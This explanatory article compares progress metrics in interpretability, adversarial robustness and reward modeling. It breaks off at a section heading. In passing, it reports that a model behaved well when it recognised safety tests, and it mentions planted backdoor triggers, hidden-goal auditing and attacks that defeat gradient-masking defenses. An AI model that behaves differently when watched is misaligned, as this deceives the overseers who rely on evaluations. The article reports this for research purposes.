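# Why interpretability lacks agreed progress metrics compared with robustness and reward modeling

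## Three research fields and what a shared measure of progress requires

Adversarial robustness, reward modeling and interpretability are three fields of machine learning that bear on whether people can rely on neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, set during training. Researchers in adversarial robustness study what happens to a network's answers when someone tampers with its inputs. Reward modeling means training one model to score another's responses as people would. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network computes between input and output. Most of the argument about measurement concerns one branch, mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behavior.

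Robustness and reward modeling both have public rankings that track progress. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand attack, and RewardBench ranks reward models by how often their scores match people's choices. Interpretability researchers have built benchmarks too, but they accept none of them as a progress metric, meaning a score that shows one result to be better than an earlier one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, lists the lack of accepted metrics among the field's main problems. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition on a benchmark released that year, but still wrote in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that measuring progress "remains challenging".

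### Three questions and their answer keys

Researchers in adversarial robustness test whether a classifier still labels an image correctly after an attacker has altered it slightly. For example, the attacker may change the brightness of each pixel a little in a photograph that people have labeled "frog", and succeeds if the classifier returns any other label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines the attack on an image x with correct label y as a search for a change δ such that the classifier's top label for x + δ is not y. The threat model specifies which changes δ are permitted. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the usual limit is 8/255 per pixel value, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers choose limits this small so that the true label should stay the same, which lets them use the original label as the correct answer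 for every permitted alteration. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under every permitted change.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the response a person preferred. For each pair, someone reads a prompt x and two responses, and marks one of them, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. The reward model r then scores each response, and gets the pair right if r(x, y⁺) > r(x, y⁻).

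Both fields therefore have ground truth, meaning correct answers that people chose independently of the model being tested. Some of these answers are wrong, since people mislabel photographs and disagree about which of two responses is better. But a researcher with a new classifier or reward model can't change the answers, and two researchers who disagree about whose model is better can check both models against the same ones.

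Interpretability researchers ask whether an explanation of how a network picks its answer is true. In a task called indirect object identification, a network must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right next word is "Mary", and even small language models predict it reliably. Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation of how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, does this. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarizes their explanation in three steps: find the two names, detect which one occurs twice, and predict the other. But a network that located the giver just before the word "gave" and then picked the remaining name would also produce "Mary". The correct output therefore doesn't show which procedure the network used, and no dataset records the true one.

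### Circuits, activation patching and sparse autoencoders

Accounts of this kind usually describe a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that its proposers say carries out a particular behavior. In language models the components are often attention heads, small units that move information from one word position to another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports 26 attention heads in the circuit for the Mary sentence in GPT-2 small. Four heads in the middle layers send a signal against predicting the repeated name. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes others, the "name mover" heads, as attending to the name that occurs once and raising its score as the next word. A further group lowers the correct name's score.

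Activation patching is the standard way to test such a claim. An activation is an intermediate value that the network computes. The experimenter runs the network on the original sentence and on a variant in which Mary gives the apple and "John" is the right answer. She then copies the output of one attention head from the variant run into the original run. If this shifts the network's output toward "John", that head was carrying information about who gave the apple. To test a whole circuit, she overwrites everything outside it with values from the variant run and checks whether the network still answers "Mary" about as strongly as before. If it does, the circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces what the whole network does.

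Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to address this problem. It is a second, smaller network that takes a list of activations h from the model, rewrites it as a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds h from z as closely as it can. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt version. The first term penalizes inaccuracy, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z is called a "feature". Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognizable thing, such as a name having just occurred for the second time, but the training formula doesn't measure whether it does.

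### What the weights leave open

Interpretability lacks ground truth even though researchers can read every weight of an open model, rerun it as often as they like and change any value inside it. In one sense, the weights are a complete and exact account of how the network works, but no person can follow that account, and it doesn't determine which shorter, readable description of the weights is correct.

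Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then listed every circuit inside it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each of these circuits, they counted the ways to interpret its units as logic gates that matched the observed activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved as each algorithm required under intervention. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 different placements. Most of these descriptions contradict one another, yet all pass the tests that interpretability researchers normally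 apply.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues concede that toy networks may be a poor guide to large language models, but they add that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear with size. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they still counted 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone. They also take seriously the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That reply is reasonable, but it means researchers should measure whether a description is useful rather than whether it is true.

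In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of GPT-2 small's 14 most influential attention heads on the Mary task. They looked for the fewest heads whose activations, swapped in from another sentence, reliably carry that sentence's answer with them, and found that three are enough. The overview's figure of 26 counts every head to which researchers assigned a part in the task, so both figures can be right. Anyone who wants to grade a new method by whether it finds "the" circuit has to choose between these two definitions first, and GPT-2's weights don't determine which one to use.

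He and colleagues also found that they could usually settle a claim about a network's insides once they had stated it precisely, for example that some set of at most three heads carries the answer at more than a given rate. In seven language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 such claims by direct intervention. This requires experiments that can distinguish the real mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make the claim false. If each trial yields at most D* units of information on that distinction, certifying the claim at error rate α takes at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. However, researchers have not agreed on which claims an explanation must get right to count as good.

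### Five requirements for a progress metric

A score needs five properties before researchers can use it to show progress in their field. Each property is a matter of degree, and a score may have some without the others.

1. A fixed target. Everyone who reports the score must be measuring the same quantity. Robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 qualifies. In interpretability, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much of the behavior they recover, and steering vectors (directions that one adds to activations to change the output) by the change in behavior, although people use all three to steer models.

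2. An answer independent of the method. A low training loss for an SAE shows that the SAE has met its own objective, and leaves open whether the model uses the features it found. Some researchers get round this by building a known circuit into a network themselves. Such planted ground truth is independent of the method, at the price of working on an artificial network.

3. The power to rank results reliably. The gap between two entries has to be larger than the variation that comes from random seeds, test samples and arbitrary settings. Circuit size would do badly as a score on this count. At one threshold, He and colleagues saw it go from two heads to three and back during the second half of one language model's training, while the model's accuracy on the task stayed put. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) compares four families of interpretability methods on falsifiability,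 reproducibility and predictability. None meets all three standards, and SAEs fail on reproducibility.

4. A link to what people want to know. A proxy metric is a score that is easy to compute and stands in for the quantity of interest. Most scores are proxies to some extent, including the established ones: Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient. For interpretability the quantity of interest might be whether researchers can catch a model that hides its aims, and a circuit's faithfulness on sentences about Mary and John is a long way from that.

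5. Wide use. A ranking with few entrants can't show where a field stands. The RobustBench paper already reported more than 120 evaluations. The competition that Arad and colleagues ran drew four teams with ten methods between them, and one of its two tracks had a single team. It was the first such event on a new benchmark and had a deadline, so the comparison is somewhat unfair, but four teams is still a small number.

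### Models, methods and understanding

Even a score with all five properties may not measure what a reader has in mind, because different scores are assigned to different things.

| What receives the score | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model | How well does this network do its job? | Robust accuracy of a classifier; pairwise accuracy of a reward model |
| A method | How well does this procedure find what is inside networks? | Faithfulness of the circuits that a search procedure returns |
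| People's understanding of a model | How much of what this network does can anyone correctly explain? | No accepted score |

In robustness and reward modeling, the score measures how well a model performs, which is mostly what people want to know. They can also judge a training method by that score, since a method for training robust classifiers is good if the classifiers it produces are robust.

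Interpretability benchmarks score methods. The 2025 competition used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), in which entrants apply their procedures to four language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, on tasks such as the Mary sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A winning entry is evidence that one procedure identifies the important components better than its rivals do. It provides very little evidence of how well anyone understands Llama-3.1 8B, and even less of how well anyone understands a newer model outside the benchmark.

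Yet when people outside the field ask about progress in interpretability, they usually mean progress in understanding models. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A better method may not narrow that gap if nobody applies it to the models in question, and researchers may come to understand a model better with tools that are years old. What they learn about one model also may not apply to another. Some of the GPT-2 models that He and colleagues examined differed only in their random training seed, yet at a strict threshold they needed different numbers of heads for the same task.

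Completeness, the term Barez and colleagues use for how much of a behavior the identified components account for, is the closest thing to a score for understanding. They would like researchers to report it alongside attribution faithfulness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. But completeness applies to one behavior at a time. To score a whole model, someone would have to list its behaviors and decide how much each counts.

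## Competing explanations for the missing measure

Researchers explain the lack of an accepted progress metric in several ways. Some hold that interpretability has no correct answers to score against. Others say that researchers never agreed on what to measure, and still others that a good measure is possible but unfinished. Another group would measure whether an explanation is useful instead of whether it is true. Critics of model evaluation in general give reasons to think that scores in robustness and reward modeling are weaker than they look, which would make the contrast with interpretability smaller.

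### No correct answer to check against

Image recognition is a common example of a field that progressed by using a shared score. For years, teams competed to classify the most images correctly in ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and methods that didn't improve the score soon lost their following. Researchers could work quickly, with loose statistics and little theory, because checking results against the labels exposed mistakes. Interpretability researchers adopted many of these habits from the rest of machine learning, but they have no such labels to check their results against. Several of their methods, including SAEs, drew great enthusiasm that faded when later work found that some of the results were noise or held only for hand-picked examples.

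Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how easily such errors arise in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied standard tools of neuroscience to the 6502, a chip from early home computers whose design is fully known. They disabled its transistors one at a time in a simulation and found some whose loss stopped one video game but not the others. These transistors perform elementary operations unrelated to any particular game, but a neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might conclude that those parts were responsible for that game. The other tools also gave plausible results that did not explain how the chip works. Interpretability researchers often disable parts of a network in the same way, but they have no known design to check their conclusions against.

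The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A score weeds out bad methods only if someone knows the correct answer independently of those methods.
2. Nobody knows the correct account of what an ordinarily trained network computes.
3. Researchers can force a network to use an algorithm of their choosing, but that network may differ from ordinary ones in ways that matter.
4. Therefore researchers can't trust any interpretability score as they trust accuracy on ImageNet.

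The third step depends on a dilemma about realism. Suppose a researcher wants a test network that sorts numbers. If she trains it in the normal way, it may learn a different sorting algorithm from the one she expects, so she has no known answer to check an explanation against. If she forces it to use a particular algorithm, she knows the answer, but the network may not resemble the ones she cares about. InterpBench, a collection of small networks with planted circuits, uses the second approach, and its creators tried hard to keep the networks realistic. Those who raise the dilemma don't think it is hopeless, but they conclude that a high score on planted circuits still needs the controls and attempts at refutation that a natural scientist would expect.

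Tests with planted flaws may be more informative when a method fails than when it succeeds. In one test, researchers hid twelve triggers in an image classifier, each causing a specific mistake, and asked people to pick the right trigger from a list with the help of nine interpretability tools. Even the better tools led people to the right choice less than half the time on average. If a tool can't reveal a trigger that researchers chose to be recognizable, it probably won't reveal a subtle flaw that arose in ordinary training. A success would be harder to interpret, because natural flaws may be nothing like the planted ones.

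Some philosophers of the field hold that there is something definite to measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits a model is well-defined. But a measure of fit may still give several explanations the highest score, as happened with the XOR circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted. To choose among them, researchers would need another standard, such as simplicity, and would have to defend using it.

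Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues more generally that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists aren't daunted by their harder task. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks interpretability must fail. But biology as a whole has no leaderboard either, so the comparison suggests that interpretability could succeed without ever having one.

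### No agreed aim

A set of correct answers to test against would be of little use to researchers who are asking different questions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) collected the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretable models. Different researchers wanted to find grounds for trusting a model, form hypotheses about causes in the outside world, learn whether the model would cope with new conditions, give human decision-makers more information, or check that decisions were fair.

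Researchers also disagreed about what makes a model interpretable. One definition requires that a person be able to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Another requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning. Some researchers require only an explanation after the fact, like those people give for their own decisions without knowing how their brains work. The same models can rank differently under these definitions. For example, a linear model with thousands of inputs may be harder to work through than a small neural network, even though people usually call linear models interpretable.

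Lipton also observed that people ask for interpretability when the usual scores, which need only a model's predictions and the correct answers, don't capture everything that matters. One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive, and a test on past records wouldn't have revealed the problem.

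This leads to an argument that the missing metric is no accident:

1. People turn to interpretability for aims that they can't yet express as a score.
2. There are several such aims, and a method that serves one may do nothing for another.
3. A shared score has to stand for one aim, or for an agreed weighting of several.
4. So the field can't have a shared score until its researchers agree on what they want.

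Adversarial robustness gives some support to the first step. In 2016 Lipton cited altered images that fool a classifier as one reason people want more than ordinary accuracy. Robustness researchers have since made part of that concern measurable by specifying a threat model. Other aims of interpretability may also become measurable, and people may then stop calling them interpretability. If so, the field will always look short of metrics, because only the problems nobody has formalized will remain in it.

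Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complained in *Position*, ten years after Lipton's paper, that researchers had built methods before settling what the methods were for. The team had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024.

| What the paper contains | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|
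| A new explanation method | 77% |
| A claimed test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A formal definition of an explanatory objective | 11% |
| A study with human users | 11% |

The language model agreed with the researchers' own answers 88% of the time, but they checked only 25 answers, so the figures are rough. The difference between 77% and 11% is too large for this imprecision to matter much.

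Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. The respondents named 40 different methods in total, and 44% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. About three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more willing to answer.

Researchers may share an aim in the 56% of papers with faithfulness tests, but they test faithfulness in different ways. For methods that highlight the important parts of an image, some researchers scramble the model's weights to see whether the highlights change, some alter the highlighted pixels, and some retrain the model without those pixels. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

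Deep learning advanced by trial and error long before anyone had a theory of it, so one could object that explainability can do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had measurable gains to guide it, whereas explainability lacks "a clear empirical signal of progress". This is a fair description, but it slightly weakens their explanation. If trial and error requires a signal of progress, the missing metric may be a cause of the confusion about aims as well as a result of it.

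They also mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, and largely exempt research into model internals done for the sake of science. So for mechanistic interpretability, the case has to rest on narrower examples. One is that researchers training an SAE must choose how sparse to make it, and no formal account connects this choice to how well the SAE explains the model.

### A young field with weak incentives

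A more hopeful explanation is that good interpretability benchmarks are possible but still new. Benchmarks such as MIB and SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, reflect this belief. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026), who helped write the position paper, calls some of the problems "growing pains of a nascent field". He hopes researchers will eventually agree on a challenge that does for interpretability what ImageNet did for computer vision.

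The reasoning is as follows:

1. A field acquires a shared measure when some researchers build candidates and reviewers expect everyone else to use them.
2. In interpretability the candidates are recent, and reviewers accept new methods without gains on a shared test.
3. Researchers and reviewers can change both of these things.
4. So the measure is missing because the work is unfinished.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that incentives explain the missing measure. In most of machine learning, a new method has to improve on established benchmarks, which have moved from toy problems to realistic ones. An interpretability paper, the argument goes, can get into a conference because its method is new. Reviewers may even dismiss a practical demonstration as engineering, so researchers have little reason to produce one.

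This is plausible, but Orgad and colleagues argue it from experience rather than from data. Their nearest data come from a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Reviewers at an event devoted to practical use were presumably looking for that fault, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary conferences.

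*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes a different problem with incentives. Its author believes that the field already has strict metrics, but that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of them, so researchers use weaker ones. To make progress, they would have to repeat earlier work under a stricter test, but few people want to write a paper that would look no more impressive than the one before it. The author proposes that the field give much more credit for rigor.

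If that is right, the lack of an accepted metric is partly a choice. Robustness researchers can publish a classifier that withstands a stronger attack because readers understand why that is harder. Interpretability researchers would need to agree on which tests are weak and which are strong before readers could tell that a circuit had passed a harder one. Even a strict scale can't rank methods that all score zero on it.

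The field's youth alone explains little of its lack of agreed metrics. Lipton described most of the problem in 2016, and interpretability has grown a great deal since. Orgad and colleagues answer that the models now studied have existed in their current form for only about five years. That explains the lack of benchmarks for language models, but not the lack of agreed definitions.

Weak incentives could also be an effect of the missing metric, since reviewers can't demand gains on a shared test until they trust one. If the argument about answer keys is correct, they may have good reasons not to trust any. Results on the new benchmarks should help to separate these explanations in the coming years. If reviewers begin to expect such results and methods improve steadily on the benchmarks, the main problem was a lack of effort. If high scores keep failing to carry over to other networks, more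 effort of the same kind won't be enough.

### Usefulness in place of truth

Some researchers accept that nobody can check whether an explanation is true and propose to measure what people can do with it. Their argument is this:

1. People study the inside of networks in order to do something, such as detect a lie, remove a fault or predict a failure.
2. Researchers can test whether a method helps with such a job, and compare it with ordinary alternatives, without knowing the network's true mechanism.
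3. So the field should judge progress by results on downstream tasks.

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide people toward some goal outside interpretability, through decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made. Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well someone has tested whether the action achieves anything.

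The original circuit for the Mary sentence ranks low on both because it came with no recommended action and no test of one. Work on AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human player, ranks high on both because researchers extracted chess ideas from the network that grandmasters could then learn.

Orgad and colleagues cite the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper, who argues that weak evaluation has held back practical tools. They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they liken to "grading on a curve". They think the comparison should include prompting (asking the model in words) and fine-tuning (training it a little further). AxBench, a benchmark of ways to steer language models, includes both, and they often do better than interpretability methods. This approach measures interpretability by what it adds beyond such simpler methods.

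The most detailed case for judging interpretability methods by their usefulness comes from researchers who regret not having done so. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations at a given sparsity. The designs improved on that measure, but nobody could say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful.

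The team learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also worked poorly for making models forget chosen information. They did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as internal signals of whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. The team concluded that SAEs were useful but had received too much of the field's effort. It doubts it could have confidently concluded this from reconstruction error.

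Google DeepMind recommends that researchers choose a "proxy task", which is a task on today's models that stands in for a larger goal for future ones. Success at a good proxy task would make researchers more confident of reaching the larger goal. But a method can succeed at a proxy task without advancing that goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie would do very well on a carelessly designed benchmark, but it would miss any lie the model told without writing this. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for such gaps between the task and the goal.

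*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full reverse engineering by comparing mechanistic understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers inspect a running program directly. Without one, they insert print statements and learn a little from each run, often while holding false assumptions that a debugger would expose at once. The essay also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially on future models that differ from current ones.

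The essay argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback. For example, researchers can replace a network's activations with ones predicted from their explanation and check whether performance drops. The author reports circuits of about half a dozen small components for behaviors roughly as complex as the Mary task, whose original circuit has more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each. The author acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained new networks from scratch to be easy to interpret.

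A critic replying to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it has absorbed more detail from the world than a person could hold in mind. The critic argues that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that might change the answer. The critic still wants ambitious projects to continue alongside other research, so the two camps disagree less about which research to support than about which results should count as progress.

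Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, objects to letting usefulness guide research. Galileo had no practical reason to turn a telescope on the sky in 1609, and he couldn't have guessed that he would see moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI now gives us a second example of intelligence to study, and that we should ask what thinking is whether or not the answer is useful. After a reader pointed out that Galileo already cared about whether the Earth moves around the Sun, Bau revised his account to say so. Galileo was curious about particular questions, though he had no downstream task in mind.

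Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau. They want the field to track usefulness without demanding it of every paper. In one of their examples, a 2021 paper described certain network layers as a kind of memory. It proposed no specific action, so it would have scored low on usefulness when it appeared, but it later led to well-tested methods for editing the facts stored in a model.

Google DeepMind is less patient with open-ended work. It tells researchers to set a time limit on exploration, then look for a task that can confirm what they found. The team aims for two weeks in its own projects but says the best length will vary. A time limit keeps researchers from wasting months, but it could also stop projects whose uses would only appear later.

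### Weaker scores elsewhere

The remaining explanation questions the comparison itself. Critics of model evaluation have mostly made their case about scores in general, but it extends naturally to robustness and reward modeling:

1. A progress metric should track what people want to know about a model.
2. Robust accuracy covers only the attacks in its threat model, and pairwise accuracy covers only the choices that certain people made between certain responses.
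3. Nobody refuses to call these progress metrics on that account, but many people do reject interpretability scores for being partial.
4. So part of the apparent gap comes from holding interpretability to a stricter standard.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* provides the main evidence that two models can score the same while one reasons soundly and the other relies on shortcuts that fail in new conditions. Models used such shortcuts in a well-known task where they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In popular datasets for the task, they could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, so the number of correct answers was a misleading measure of understanding.

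Anthropic met a similar problem when it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful or deceptive behavior. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of such behavior unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers then exposed the weakness of this behavioral score with an interpretability method. When they subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

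The 8% figure is uncertain too. Google DeepMind warns that in this kind of work it is hard to tell whether an intervention has removed a model's awareness of being tested or changed its behavior through some side effect. The case shows that an accepted score can be badly wrong, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

Lacking an accepted score is also a different problem from having a flawed one. Researchers found the shortcuts in the sentence task because the data and labels were fixed and public, so anyone could rerun a model with half the input missing. They could then build harder datasets and see scores fall. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares interpretability with the development of more capable AI, which has advanced rapidly on imperfect metrics although nobody can define its final goal precisely. The comparison supports using imperfect metrics in interpretability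 too, but this works only if enough researchers use the same ones, and so far they haven't.

If this argument succeeds, it leaves less to explain, but it doesn't explain why interpretability researchers have failed to agree on a score. How much less depends on how serious the faults of robust accuracy and pairwise accuracy are, which examples from other kinds of test can't show.

### Which explanations fit together

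Several of these explanations can be true at once. If interpretability has no ground truth to check its findings against, that is a good reason to measure usefulness, since a downstream task can supply an independent result. The field can also be both young and confused about its aims. Srinivas holds both views, and thinks a young field has to agree on definitions first. Any of the other explanations is also compatible with the view that robustness scores are overrated.

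Measuring usefulness doesn't remove the disagreement about aims, because someone must still choose the tasks. Orgad and colleagues report that some researchers count only AI safety as a proper goal and regard better performance as a risk, because it could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Orgad and colleagues want both to count. They also list audiences with different needs, such as an engineer who may want to know why a model made an error and a regulator who wants a summary of the whole system. Measuring usefulness to these people could require a separate score for each job.

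The sharpest conflict is between the argument about answer keys and the belief that better benchmarks only take more work. If results on planted circuits are weak evidence about ordinary networks, then a larger collection of planted circuits won't provide the missing measure. Defenders of full reverse engineering similarly disagree with Google DeepMind, which wants to judge even ambitious work by how much it helps on tasks. The defenders would count a correct and complete account of a network as progress before anyone had used it.

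### Points in dispute

The disagreements come down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. How firm are the scores in the other two fields? If the leading classifiers and reward models keep their places when researchers change the attack or the set of human judgments, the contrast with interpretability is real. If the rankings change a great deal, the other fields have agreed on a score without having a dependable measure.

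2. Do planted answers carry over to ordinary networks? Even the advocates of usefulness are divided in their own minds here. Google DeepMind praises a test in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to uncover it, because the correct answer was known. Yet the team leaves models built for such purposes off its list of generally useful settings, since findings about them may be quirks that don't generalize. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of how methods rank on planted answers and how they rank on networks that nobody has altered.

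3. Do proxy metrics track the truth? Reconstruction error and circuit faithfulness are easy to compute, and each could improve while explanations get no better. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose to treat the value of any such metric as a hypothesis, and to check for each task whether methods that score higher actually help people more. That would show whether a metric predicts usefulness. Whether it also picks out true explanations is harder to test, because outside planted networks there is nothing to compare them with.

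4. Does usefulness show understanding? Orgad and colleagues think it is at least evidence, since a finding that survives practical use is less likely to be an artifact of the analysis. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's change of course at Google DeepMind, pointed out that simple steering had worked better on Claude Sonnet than complex methods. His team's written account adds that the researchers who did it had a very incomplete understanding of the model. yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, predicts that if researchers keep one scoreboard for understanding and another for practical effect, the second will take over. An example from *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* shows what they might then lose. Suppose that in a translation model's training data every doctor is a man and every man is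 a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose masculine words. The neuron may detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it may detect men, which would not. Switching it off has the same effect on that data in both cases, so a successful intervention there can't tell a researcher which account is right.

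## How firm the scores for adversarial robustness are

Robust accuracy has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. Researchers estimate it by attacking the network, and for years their attacks were often too weak to give a reliable figure. The score became trustworthy between 2018 and 2020, after researchers worked out why so many defenses had looked stronger than they were.

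### Upper and lower bounds

An image x with correct label y counts toward a classifier's robust accuracy only if the classifier f satisfies

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ,

where Δ is the set of changes that the threat model permits. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 pixel values, and at 8/255 each of them can move up to eight steps in either direction, so there are far too many altered versions to try. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means that no fast general method is known.

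Researchers test robustness by searching for a counterexample, a permitted alteration to an image that the classifier gets wrong. If they find one, the classifier isn't robust on that image, and anyone can confirm this by running the classifier once on the altered image. If they find none, a better search might still succeed, so the accuracy that remains after an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

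A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an image will alter its label. The share of images that have one is a lower bound, because the classifier may also be robust on images where the proof method fails. Together these give

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The two bounds are occasionally close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose creators had certified an accuracy of 93.32%. Its accuracy under attack was 93.96%, so the bounds differ by only 64 of the 10,000 test images. Digits are an easy case, though. Certificates often understate a network's robustness considerably, especially if its creators didn't train it for certification, so RobustBench reports only upper bounds.

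Interpretability has neither bound. An experimenter can refute a specific claim about a circuit with one intervention, and He and colleagues certified narrow claims about small sets of attention heads. But a bound has to apply to some quantity, and interpretability researchers haven't agreed on one equivalent to robust accuracy. Even after a circuit passes ten tests, nobody can say how many more it would have to pass.

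### Defenses that hid their gradients

Most attacks on image classifiers use gradients. The gradient tells the attacker how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, which a function L measures. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾))).

It moves every pixel value by η in the direction that increases the error, and P then pulls back any value past the limit.

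This attack fails when the gradient is useless, even if the classifier is fragile. Researchers call the problem gradient masking, and it can arise from simple arithmetic. A classifier gives each label i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The usual measure of error is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct label, and its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

with the sum running over the wrong labels. If someone multiplies all the scores by 1,000, the classifier makes exactly the same decisions, but p_y may come so close to 1 that the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with nearly this problem. It kept 79.67% accuracy under an attack that used the standard error measure and 41.16% under one that used a different measure.

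Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against attackers who know everything about the network, but none had a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to attackers. Some used operations that have no gradient, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit.

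For each type there was a way around the obstacle. For example, some defenses cleaned up an image before passing it to the classifier, using a step with no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the whole system as usual but left the cleaning step out when they calculated the gradient. Against random defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defenses, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. (Several of the original papers had combined their defense with another one, and these figures are for the new defense alone.)

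The two defenses that did not depend on masking both used adversarial training, which trains the network to classify attacked images correctly. The better one, proposed by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking. One is that an attack without access to gradients does better than an attack with full access, which shouldn't happen because the second attacker knows strictly more. Another is that an attack fails on some images even when it is allowed to change them without limit. Other researchers began to treat these signs as a complete test, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs miss some cases.

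### AutoAttack and RobustBench

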